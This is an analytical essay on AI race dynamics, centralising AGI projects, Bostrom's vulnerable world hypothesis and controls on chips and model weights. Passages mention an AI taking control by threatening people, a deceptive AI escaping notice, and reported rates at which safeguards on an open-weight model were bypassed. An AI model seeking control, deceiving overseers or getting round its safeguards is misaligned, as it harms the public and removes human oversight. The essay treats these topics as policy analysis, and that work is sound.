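The 75% risk with three racing laboratories comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan fitted the rest of the model around it. If that risk is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to about 4%. The direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size. Gan also tried a version in which each extra laboratory adds its own danger instead of sharing a fixed total. Each laboratory may then race less hard once there are more than three, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five laboratories.

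In this model, a single laboratory would go as slowly as three bound by a common rule, so an enforceable rule could provide the same safety benefit as a merger. Voluntary restraint by one laboratory does much less. If one of the three slows to the common pace, the others cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord requires safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Even if it led every laboratory to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall only to 54%. A speed limit agreed between competitors could also conflict with antitrust law.

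Gan's other remedy for racing is for every laboratory to publish its capability findings immediately, so that nobody can get ahead. But foreign rivals can read publications too, as Gan notes, and so can anyone who wants to misuse AI. The policy could therefore slow the race while increasing the number of capable actors.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more firms make the race riskier, because splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. A firm that drops out would still suffer if another firm caused a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they also make it more dangerous depends on whether there are more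 or fewer firms than the critical number. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the researchers therefore see merit in limiting the number of competitors and then giving those that remain more resources. They also favor considering a public project that puts safety first, which could encourage private firms to be more careful.

Competition can sometimes delay a product's release. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a firm may hold back a product to learn from a rival's experience with a similar one. The behavioural evidence is thin. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to a player's position in the race and the opponent's behaviour, but this finding comes from exploratory analysis of a short, simplified game in which reckless players endangered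 only themselves.

### One Western project or several

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines a proposal for the US government to centralise Western AGI development. The government would either merge the existing projects, nearly all of them American, or shut down all but the leading one. The paper tentatively concludes that this would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

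A merger would reduce racing within the West, although teams inside the new project might still compete. Forethought expects the benefit to be modest because governments could regulate several developers instead. Competition can also improve safety when developers look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, or win customers with more reliable products. There is little sign so far that these forces are strong enough. Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence that voluntary safety measures at several leading developers work in the long run, and they note that a company risks losing customers to a less careful one if it delays a release for more testing.

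Merging American developers could either lengthen or shorten the country's lead over China. Pooling their computing power might lengthen it, which would give the United States time to stop and test its systems at the most dangerous stage. But China might centralise its own development in response, or try to slow the United States down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. The merged project might also lose time to bureaucracy and produce fewer new ideas. If Congress had funded it to beat China, the project's leaders would find it politically hard to pause even if they had time.

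A longer lead might not calm the rivalry. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, finds that a state that is behind holds off from using a risky technology until it catches up, if it is not very capable or the rivals are only moderately hostile. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the model as showing that a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. A crash programme to beat China could therefore be dangerous, because it could raise enmity while widening the gap.

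The case for merging developers is stronger when it comes to preventing theft. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend, more money to defend them with and closer help from American intelligence agencies. If three developers each had an independent 10% chance of having their model weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be 27%, so merging them would reduce the risk unless the merged project's own chance of theft were at least that high. Forethought replies that a merged project would be a more tempting target, that attacks might start earlier, and that a very large project could have more employees and buildings to protect than the companies it replaced. The government could also provide or require strong security for several separate developers. Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to protect weights from less capable thieves than from China, which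 has both the skill and the strongest motive to steal them.

Better security for model weights could intensify the race. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues that winning is worth less if the loser can steal the winner's model, so protecting the model makes winning more valuable and losing worse. Forethought considers this possibility but still expects secure weights to reduce racing, because the United States would feel safer in its lead.

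Forethought's main objection to a merged project is that it would concentrate power. With no competitors, few people outside the project would have both the expertise to detect wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. The project would not need to sell its best systems to stay in business, so the rest of the world would probably get weaker AI, and get it later. It would also be closer to the government, since a president can follow one project much more closely than five. All of this would make it easier for a small group to seize permanent control.

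A government could try to prevent this by letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, requiring the project to reveal what its systems can do, and forbidding it to lobby or invest in the media. Such rules are easier to abandon than competition is, because a company that must outsell its rivals has to keep selling even if its leaders would rather not. Forethought had seen no plan that would stop a very powerful project from ignoring the checks on it.

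This conclusion depends on how likely the other disasters are. Forethought's paper puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) below 10%, lower than many people in the field do. The paper accepts that its conclusion would be wrong if only a single project could be made secure, if governments could not regulate several, or if China could not speed up much in response. A reader who expects racing developers to lose control of their systems, as in Gan's scenario, where the risk is 75%, has much more to gain from a merger.

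### One bad apple or one good one

The best case for merging came from a critic in the comments on *Should there be just one western AGI project*, the forum version of the essay. The critic compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains both aligned systems, which do what people want, and misaligned ones. Each extra project means more draws. The critic argues that a misaligned system does more harm than an aligned one can prevent, because destroying is easier than protecting. People die easily, and an AI could take control by threatening a few of them. The defences that would work, such as controlling who may use advanced computers, are forms of central control. An aligned system that arrives three months before a misaligned one therefore doesn't help much, and the best policy is to make few draws and inspect each one carefully before the next.

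One of the essay's authors answered that a single responsible laboratory might make the others safer. It could find a way to align powerful AI and share it, produce convincing evidence that ordinary training makes AI seek power, or demonstrate safety practices that are practical enough for others to copy. The author would rather have five projects, two of which have solved alignment, than one project with a two in five chance of solving it.

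Suppose each project independently has a 40% chance of producing a safe system. With five projects, the chance that all five systems are safe is 1%, and the chance that at least one is safe is 92%. Five projects are therefore much worse than one if any unsafe system can cause a catastrophe, and much better if one safe system is enough to prevent it. Whether merging reduces the risk depends much more on which of these assumptions is right than on how often projects fail.

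The critic gave sharing a solution to alignment a 75% chance of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe if it happened, compared with 30% for sharing the evidence and 20% for sharing the safety practices. But the critic doubted that a company would give such a valuable solution to its competitors. The author thought that many companies' missions would favour sharing, and that a company that kept its solution secret could still use its aligned AI to test whether others' systems were safe. But the author conceded that the balance could reverse once AI can design world-ending weapons, because one malicious or careless project could then do damage that no number of good ones could undo.

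That concession matters most for misuse, since a responsible laboratory cannot undo an attack that someone carries out with another laboratory's model. But merging the American developers would do little to prevent such attacks, because the Chinese companies would keep publishing their models' weights.

They also disagreed about what counts as centralisation. The critic thought regulation strict enough to determine who may train which models was effectively centralisation. The author saw a regulator that approves training runs as very different from one organisation that does all the training and has sole control of the result.

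Some people favour merging early because they think it will happen anyway, and would rather plan it than improvise. They expect training to become too expensive for more than one project, or the leader to pull so far ahead that nobody can catch up, or the government to take over for reasons of national security. Forethought doubts these predictions. Two projects can survive if revenue is more than twice the cost of training, and governments often work with several defence contractors. To keep the leader from pulling too far ahead, a government could make it sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model.

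### The case for several centres of power

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a forum essay, makes a more general case against putting all advanced AI under one authority. It might lock in its own values for everyone, and over time it might become slow and unwilling to change. Control of the authority would be the greatest prize in politics, and the people who fight hardest for such prizes are often the most ruthless. A single organisation would also probably do less testing than a field of competitors and outside researchers, so a deceptive AI would be more likely to go unnoticed. Even the prospect of one side gaining total control could lead a nuclear rival to attack first.

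The essay also points out that concentrated rule has historically coincided with totalitarianism and mass killing. That record is relevant, but it comes from states that existed alongside others, and no single authority has ever governed the world. The essay concedes that having several powers is also dangerous, because more groups could get the means to cause a catastrophe, each could try to take over, and all could be stuck in a race that none of them wants.

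The essay suggests that one way to escape such races is to use AI to make promises more credible. If two AI agents can read each other's code, each can check that the other will keep an agreement before committing to it. Another suggestion is to design systems so that a failure in one part does not spread to the others. The essay's example is seL4, the small core of an operating system, which gives each component access only to what it needs, so an attacker who breaks into one component cannot take over the rest. This principle helps against faults and hackers and may help against corrupt officials, but it helps less against a pathogen, which spreads whether or not the institutions around it are separate.

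These arguments are strongest against a single world authority. If the American developers merged, the combined developer would still have rivals in China but none in the United States. Keeping two or three American developers would meet that objection without giving anyone new the means to build dangerous systems.

Forethought describes two compromises. A central project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Or several developers could keep building their own models but need approval to train a much more capable one from a central body, which could block dangerous models. Either way, one organisation would decide when to allow the next large increase in AI capabilities. In the second design, that organisation would own no frontier AI that its leaders could use against the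 public.

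## The vulnerable world hypothesis

Merging AI developers or licensing their largest training runs can prevent a catastrophe only while causing one takes a large developer. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is about technologies so easy or tempting to misuse that safety might require mass surveillance and something close to a world government. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *Vulnerable world hypothesis* traces the basic worry to 1945, when the philosopher Bertrand Russell asked the House of Lords whether a scientific society can survive or is bound to destroy itself.

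### Easy nukes

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Szilard was annoyed, went for a walk, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which reactors and bombs rely on. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

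Szilard would have tried to keep this secret. But he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would spread the secret. Suppose he and Albert Einstein convinced President Roosevelt, and the government closed every university physics department. The dismissed researchers would wonder what the danger was. Some would work it out, and one of them would boast about it or publish it in protest. Physicists abroad would also discover it. Confiscating the materials would work no better, since civilisation cannot do without metal, and people could still find broken glass for a long time.

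In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, after a few cities are destroyed, governments might execute people on the spot for owning forbidden materials, pay informants and raid homes. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb, and the danger returns when the survivors relearn how to make glass and electricity.

Nobody in 1933 could have ruled this out. Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that energy is not what makes nuclear weapons expensive. An explosion equal to a thousand tonnes of TNT releases about as much energy as $50,000 of wholesale electricity. Experts can also be badly wrong about what is possible. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said the atomic bomb would never go off, "and I speak as an expert in explosives".

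### The hypothesis and its terms

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can draw balls but cannot put them back. Nobody has drawn a black one yet, which he attributes to luck.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

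1. Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch people closely enough, or intervene fast enough, to make it virtually impossible for individuals and small groups to commit illegal acts, even acts that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
2. Limited global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve problems that require states to cooperate, especially when vital security interests are at stake.
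3. Diverse motivations. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

"Devastation" means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than 50% in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity, and world GDP fell by 15% or less in the Great Depression. Bostrom set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know how much harm would outweigh reasonable objections to mass surveillance or world government.

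Civilisation could survive even if the hypothesis is true. A vulnerable world can change one of the three features in time, and a vulnerability can end when somebody invents an affordable defence. The hypothesis also gives no date, so it could be true and make no difference for centuries.

### Four types, and where AI fits

In a Type-1 vulnerability, such as easy nukes, mass destruction is so easy that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly cause it. A more destructive weapon can create this vulnerability even if it is harder to make. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small atomic bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions in a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years.

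In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so. During the Cold War, each superpower could strike back after a surprise attack, partly because its enemy could not expect to find all its missile submarines. Bostrom imagines a world where submarines were easy to track and missile launches were hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would have survived more or less intact, so fear of the other side striking first could have been enough to start a war that neither wanted.

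A Type-2b vulnerability arises when many actors each gain from doing something slightly damaging, and the combined damage is devastating. An example is a world in which greenhouse gases cause 15 or 20°C of warming instead of about 3°C. Each driver or factory does little harm, but all of them have a reason to keep burning fuel.

Type 0 covers accidents that even perfect cooperation would not prevent, because everyone wrongly believes the technology is safe. For example, a physics experiment might start a reaction that turns the whole planet into "strange matter". Physicists consider the chance negligible, but calculations can be wrong. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not add to the explosion.

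Advanced AI could create any of these vulnerabilities, and the danger would come from different people in each case. An open-weight model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen would be a Type-1 vulnerability, in which the danger comes from individuals and small groups. Bostrom lists AI among the technologies that might give states a reason to strike first, and he describes the race to build superintelligence as a possible Type-2a case. A system that all developers wrongly agreed was safe would be a Type-0 vulnerability. Type 2b might fit a world where millions of organisations each gain by handing a few more decisions to AI, until people can no longer take back control.

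Restricting the number of capable actors mainly addresses Type 1 vulnerabilities. It could even contribute to a special case of Type 2a that Bostrom mentions, in which rulers with an AI police force and robot workers no longer need their people and kill many of them. He adds that such rulers might also have less reason to kill anyone, since they would already be secure and rich.

### Ruling out the remedies

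Bostrom considers four general ways to protect a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing individuals much more effectively and making states cooperate. He argues that the first two offer only limited protection.

Giving up technological progress altogether would mean stopping nearly all invention everywhere. Bostrom considers this unrealistic, and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* questions whether technological development has to continue. Bostrom accepts that abandoning one dangerous line of research is easier than abandoning all of them. He would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, for instance, because slightly cheaper nuclear power is not worth making bombs easier to build. More broadly, he favours "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous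 technologies and speeding up protective ones so that defences arrive first. This can delay the danger, but it cannot give lasting protection against a weapon for which no good defence is possible.

Changing motives does little against Type 1, because even a much smaller apocalyptic residual would still include someone. It is more promising for Type 2a, where only a few governments need to become less hostile. A safe first strike would be much less alarming if the two powers got on as well as Finland and Sweden. For Type 2b, Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person some share of their yearly income but devastates civilisation if half of humanity takes it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1% could be enough to tempt half of humanity. If people became so much more altruistic that the saving needed to tempt half of them rose from 1% to 2%, this would prevent disaster only if the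 actual saving were between 1% and 2%.

Narrower measures have gaps too. Keeping a discovery secret fails because other people make it independently. Controlling materials works when a weapon requires something rare, like plutonium, but not when it requires only something common, like glass. Punishment does not deter the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Extra caution by one developer or government achieves little if less cautious ones later develop the same technology.

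That leaves preventive policing that can stop almost any highly illegal act before it happens, and global governance that can make states cooperate even when they have powerful reasons to cheat or stay out. Some vulnerabilities require only one of these. A global authority could deal with extreme warming without watching individuals, because emissions build up slowly and governments can hold polluters responsible afterwards. A technology that made it safe for states to strike first would also require global governance, since the states themselves would be the danger. Better policing at home might even make wars worse because, as Bostrom notes, the bloodiest wars depended on modern states' ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda.

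If a pathogen that could kill billions were easy to make, every state would have to stop its own people from releasing it. A state that refused, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would endanger everyone, so the others would need a way to compel it. The same would be true of a published AI model that let novices make such a pathogen.

Bostrom rejects the weaker remedies only as general solutions, meaning ones that would work for any technology that might be invented. A particular technology may be much easier to control. He suggests, for example, that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need to own a synthesis machine. Training dangerous AI takes scarce chips, which makes it easier to control, as with plutonium, but anyone can copy the finished weights, which makes them hard to control, as with glass. The case for watching everyone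 applies to AI only if it turns out to be more like glass and defences also fail.

### The High-tech Panopticon

To illustrate very strong preventive policing, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI interprets them in real time, including the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the system alerts a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send police or a drone. People may remove the tag only in places with enough sensors of their own. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names, while AI and human overseers monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately, as a reminder of the other ways a government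 could use such a system.

At $140 per person a year, monitoring 8 billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion. Bostrom puts the cost at under 1% of world GDP and thinks the savings from reduced crime could more than cover it. The $140 is an example of a price at which universal monitoring would be affordable, not an estimate of the system's cost. He expects cheaper cameras, storage and computing to make something like this system possible soon.

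Accuracy may be a bigger obstacle than price. Suppose the apocalyptic residual numbers 8,000 people, and they all try to use a weapon that can devastate civilisation in a single attack. To reduce the expected number of successful attacks to 0.1, the system could miss no more than one attempt in 80,000. It would also have to avoid false alarms, because wrongly flagging one innocent person in 10,000 would mean flagging 800,000 people, or a hundred for every real attacker. Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would probably strongly support imprisoning people even at that ratio of innocent people to attackers. A milder version would require only people on a watch list to wear the tags, but then the authorities would have to know in advance whom to list.

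### What the argument claims

Bostrom does not recommend building the Panopticon. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He also warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone, and make people timid and conventional. A harmful ideology or interest group could capture a world government, and with no other states to try alternatives, the mistake might never be corrected.

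He says little about these dangers because he considers them well known, and he gives no overall verdict on whether they outweigh the benefits. He claims that the hypothesis gives one reason to favour stronger policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, nevertheless treat Bostrom's paper as an uncritical embrace of security thinking that leads to "pervasive planetary surveillance". Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, considers this a misunderstanding, because the measures Bostrom discusses vary in severity with the size of the threat. Hobson and Corry also object that somebody has to decide what counts as a threat to "humanity", and a powerful state could present its own interests as everyone's. This objection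 is harder to answer, because Bostrom's argument does not exclude that possibility. He accepts that a single dominant superpower could in theory provide the necessary global governance.

### Acting before the danger is visible

Bostrom thinks it could be too late to act once a black ball comes into view. Both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, and disarmament could have saved them more than $10 trillion, yet decades of effort achieved only limited cuts to their arsenals. One reluctant country can delay an agreement for years, and by the time it is ready, another may have changed its mind. Some treaties have worked better, such as the Montreal Protocol, which successfully dealt with damage to the ozone layer. But any treaty takes time to negotiate, and a surveillance system would take many years to build. There might be only hours or days of warning if a laboratory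 publishes a discovery and a blogger then explains how anyone could use it to commit mass murder.

A government could therefore build the surveillance system in advance and leave it mostly unused. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", and he admits that even a standby system may make oppression more likely. He replies that its designers could require several independent parties to consent before anyone uses it, and that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a crisis. Even if the risk of totalitarianism rose, he thinks it might be worth accepting. But a system built with good intentions could later pass to bad leaders. Bostrom notes that even a well-run system could inspire other systems that lack the same democratic safeguards.

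In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues more narrowly that governments may one day want to restrain AI development and find that it is too late, because the hardware has spread, algorithms have improved or somebody has released a catastrophically dangerous model. Nobody may be able to tell when that point is near, so Barnett recommends early measures that cost relatively little now. Keeping this option open is a much smaller step than building the Panopticon, since it concerns AI development and not everyone's daily life. It is less clear how much governments would have to intervene in other countries. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the minimum intervention needed to keep the world stable as an open question, and gives AI-enabled surveillance as an example.

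AI may also give more warning than Bostrom's worst case. Since open-weight models trail closed ones by months, a dangerous capability is likely to appear in a closed model before anyone can download it. That would leave months to respond rather than hours or days, but he thinks a treaty or surveillance system could take years.

### Doubts about the danger

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) wrote that he had yet to see any data series showing that individuals and small groups can do more damage than they used to. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who compared weapons using an index of lethality. Sandberg found that the deadliest weapons became enormously more powerful up to the hydrogen bomb, but that nuclear weapons were about as lethal per dollar as an AK-47 and the heavier weapons needed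 large teams. One reader objected that someone who steals a weapon does not pay what it cost to build.

The lack of a trend is better evidence that the danger is not yet urgent than that the hypothesis is false. A discovery that made nuclear weapons easy to build would have broken any earlier trend almost immediately. AI could also change the trend by doing work that now requires large teams. The UK AI Security Institute's figures on how cheaply open models can attempt a network attack could begin to supply the data Hanson wanted, though they come from simulations and do not measure actual harm.

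Hanson also warns that "bad cases make bad law". It is very hard to weigh an unlikely catastrophe that stronger government would prevent against one that it would cause. He argues that researchers who look for new reasons to want more government should look just as hard for new reasons to want less. Bostrom can reply that he never claimed to have weighed both sides, but then his paper alone cannot justify mass surveillance.

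Another objection is that if destroying the world were easy, it would already have happened by chance. Nielsen answers that only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter have arisen by chance, whereas an attacker who understands chemistry or physics can search for dangerous ones. He contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely ever to appear. He says many technology enthusiasts assume this without argument. Neither hypothesis can be tested in the usual way, because both concern every technology that anyone might ever invent.

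Huemer (2020), in *The Case for Tyranny*, is more certain of the danger. He argues that technology keeps getting more powerful and cheaper to use, and that almost anything that can do great good can also do great harm. If this continues, he says, one person will eventually be able to destroy everything, and among 8 billion people somebody will want to. Huemer rejects targeted restrictions because nobody can foresee every dangerous technology, and defences because attack is usually cheaper. When the Soviet Union considered building a missile shield, US defence secretary Robert McNamara warned that the Americans would build enough extra missiles to overwhelm it. The only option Huemer sees left is constant monitoring of everyone, especially government officials, and he asks readers to suggest something better.

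One reader answered that states have historically been the best means of destroying whole peoples. Huemer agreed, but said this did not solve the problem of lone attackers. Another reader suggested making sellers of dangerous equipment liable for what buyers do with it, so that they would vet their customers. A third thought a better upbringing might help. Huemer replied that upbringing already makes murder rare, but not rare enough for a world where everyone can destroy the species.

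Bostrom's weakest claim is that defence generally loses, which he supports with a single military example. In a discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, Tabarrok (2022) argues that very good vaccines, protective equipment or genetic improvements to the immune system would be enough to defend against a biological black ball. Bostrom also supports better air filters and outbreak monitoring, but warns that such measures cover only some scenarios and may not work for ever.

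### Doubts about the cure

*The Fragile World Hypothesis* (Manheim, 2020) describes how civilisation could collapse without any black ball. Useful technologies could come to depend on each other until one failure brings down the rest. After the Japanese tsunami of 2011, for example, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from one factory, which the disaster had shut down. If a system needs all its components, its risk of failing grows with their number, just as the risk of an attack grows with the number of independent actors. A system with 100 components that each have an independent 1% chance of failing has a 63% chance of failing.

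Collapse would require several further conditions. Technology must keep favouring efficiency over resilience in at least one critical system, such as farming, and the resulting weaknesses must be hard to spot. People must be unable to go back to simpler methods. Failures must be rare enough for complexity to build up, but connected enough to spread. Manheim argues that these conditions are plausible but does not show that they all hold. If they do, monitoring everyone would not help, because nobody intends harm, though restricting technology and strengthening global governance might. Central control could also add a weakness, since Bostrom concedes that a world government would be a single point of failure.

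Surveillance might also create more of the people it is meant to catch. Ćirković argues that totalitarianism turns some people against humanity. He calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. More surveillance could push a society towards totalitarianism and so produce more would-be destroyers, who would seem to justify still more surveillance.

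Ćirković relies heavily on the novel and does not measure the effect, which would have to be large for surveillance to backfire. If a system stops 90% of attacks but doubles the number of attackers, successful attacks still fall to a fifth of their previous level, and the number of attackers would have to rise tenfold to cancel the benefit.

Ćirković's other proposal is to identify dangerous technologies before anyone invents them. New technologies depend on earlier ones, so invention is less random than Bostrom's urn makes it look. Researchers could map these dependencies like the technology trees in strategy games. Ćirković compares such a map to the knowledge of a good car mechanic, who can find a fault without knowing the specifications of every part. Governments could then restrict a few branches of research and leave the rest alone. Ćirković accepts that this could count as a form of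 the risk assessment Bostrom already discusses.

The map itself could be dangerous, because assessing risks can spread harmful information, as Bostrom notes. Nielsen recounts how Ted Taylor, a leading designer of American nuclear weapons, told a writer that there was a very simple way to make a crude bomb but refused to describe it. After reading the interview, the physicist Peter Zimmerman worked out a design. The bomb still required about a dozen kilograms of plutonium oxide, which is hard to get. A map of dangerous AI capabilities would give attackers similar hints, and it would be safe to publish only if something else they needed stayed as scarce as plutonium.

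## Whether dangerous capability can be kept to a few

Some writers hope that governments can keep dangerous AI as scarce as plutonium. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) presents a clear version of this plan. It seeks to keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, and relies on deterrence to restrain rival superpowers.

### Securing chips, weights and models

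Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres to check the chips there against the declared inventory, with help from tamper-evident cameras and satellite images. Officials would also verify the disposal of old chips, so that nobody could report working chips as broken and secretly resell them.

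Changes to the chips' firmware, the software closest to the hardware, could make smuggling harder still. A chip can estimate its location from how long signals take to travel between it and known landmarks. The estimate is accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. Manufacturers could make chips that shut down after crossing a forbidden border, that need regular coded permission to keep working, or that connect only to chips on an approved list.

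These measures would make it hard for a terrorist group to gather the thousands of chips needed to train a large model. They would do much less to stop a group that only wants to run one, since the weights of Kimi K3 fit in the memory of eighteen H100s. Hendrycks and colleagues expect firmware to reduce smuggling without ending it. American licences also don't cover chips that China makes for itself. Hendrycks and colleagues hope China will track those chips to keep them from terrorists, just as the United States and Russia's shared interest in keeping uranium from terrorists led the United States to help Russia secure its supply after the Soviet Union collapsed.

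To protect weights and unpublished research, companies would limit access to the staff who need it, vet employees, and watch for insiders who might leak a model because they believe everyone should have it. Governments would share what they know about hackers' methods. Hendrycks and colleagues want this security to stop well-resourced terrorists but consider it implausible to stop a superpower's spies. Trying to stop those spies could take years and drive away foreign researchers, and Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most US AI companies.

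They worry more about companies publishing model weights than about a superpower stealing them, because terrorists are far more likely than a government to make a bioweapon. Computer security cannot stop a company from publishing its own model, so they propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

The remaining measures apply to models the public can use. Developers can train a model to decline dangerous requests, scan users' prompts and the model's answers, and interrupt the model when its internal activity suggests it is working on weapons. They can also check customers' identities and give a virologist, for instance, more access than an anonymous new account. Governments would test these safeguards, and developers would be presumed partly liable for catastrophic misuse of their systems. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some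 protected systems withstood tens of thousands of attempts to bypass their safeguards before one succeeded.

Most of this works only while the developer runs the model. AISI notes that people with the weights can often easily undo the training that makes a model decline requests. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested simple ways around the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The methods worked between 64% and 100% of the time, but never against Anthropic's protected Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of other open models.

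Hendrycks and colleagues argue that several imperfect layers of protection can together keep the risk low. This works best if the layers fail independently. Three such layers that each stop 90% of attackers would let only one in a thousand through. But one company's decision to publish a model can defeat chip controls, security against theft and built-in safeguards together, because an attacker who downloads the model needs few chips, steals nothing and can strip out the safeguards.

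### Frontier and fixed capability

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner agrees with advocates of restriction that advanced AI could make massive attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, that one success could be catastrophic, and that society is not ready. But she rejects their conclusion that only a strict nonproliferation regime can manage the danger.

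Her objection rests on a distinction between two policy targets. A frontier target covers the most capable systems at any given time, whatever they can do. Those systems keep getting more expensive to train, so a government can concentrate on a few enormous projects. A fixed-capability target is meant to prevent access to a particular ability, such as helping a novice to hack a power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage. The first system with that ability may be extremely expensive, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly. Preventing terrorist misuse means restricting a fixed capability, because a terrorist can use any model that is good enough, even if better ones exist.

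Toner asks readers to imagine that building a small nuclear bomb took less uranium, and less enrichment, every year. At first, governments could track large quantities of uranium and advanced enrichment plants. But ordinary soil contains a little uranium, so eventually they would have to monitor everyone with enough land. Each year there would be more people, places and materials to monitor, so the controls would become more invasive and less effective. Nuclear weapons have not become easier to make in this way, but Toner argues that AI has. A task that requires one of the world's best computing clusters can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. The gap may be even shorter. An August 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year.

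One reply is that the frontier is what matters, because defenders will always have the newest models and could use them to block attacks made with older ones. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases. But a hospital does not become secure just because a better model exists, and a vaccine designed by AI still needs factories and people willing to take it.

She proposes instead to prepare society for a new capability during the "adaptation buffer", her term for the time between the capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. She favours limited efforts to lengthen that time, including the current practice of keeping the most advanced models private. She also thinks chip controls could help limit how many actors can build world-class computing clusters, though they are useless for stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement. She does not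 claim that her approach is sure to work, because there may be too little time to adapt if AI advances very fast or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes published models much better at hacking.

The two sides are closer than Toner suggests. She reads Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting to block access indefinitely, but they write that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" and that it gives policymakers time to make society more resilient. They also recommend strengthening infrastructure and stockpiling protective equipment. The two sides still disagree about how much monitoring to accept for a longer delay, which depends on how fast the cost falls.

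### How quickly the cost falls

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the efficiency of AI algorithms improves about sixfold a year. Developers can therefore reach the same level of ability with a sixth of the computation after one year and a thirty-sixth after two. If the first training run costs $C, the cost after t years is

C / 6^t

The table applies this to a run that first costs $100 million. It also shows how many chips it would take to finish the run in sixty days, assuming the price of renting a chip stays at $2 an hour.

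| Years after the first run | Cost of matching it | Chips needed for a sixty-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 35,000 |
| 1 | $17 million | 5,800 |
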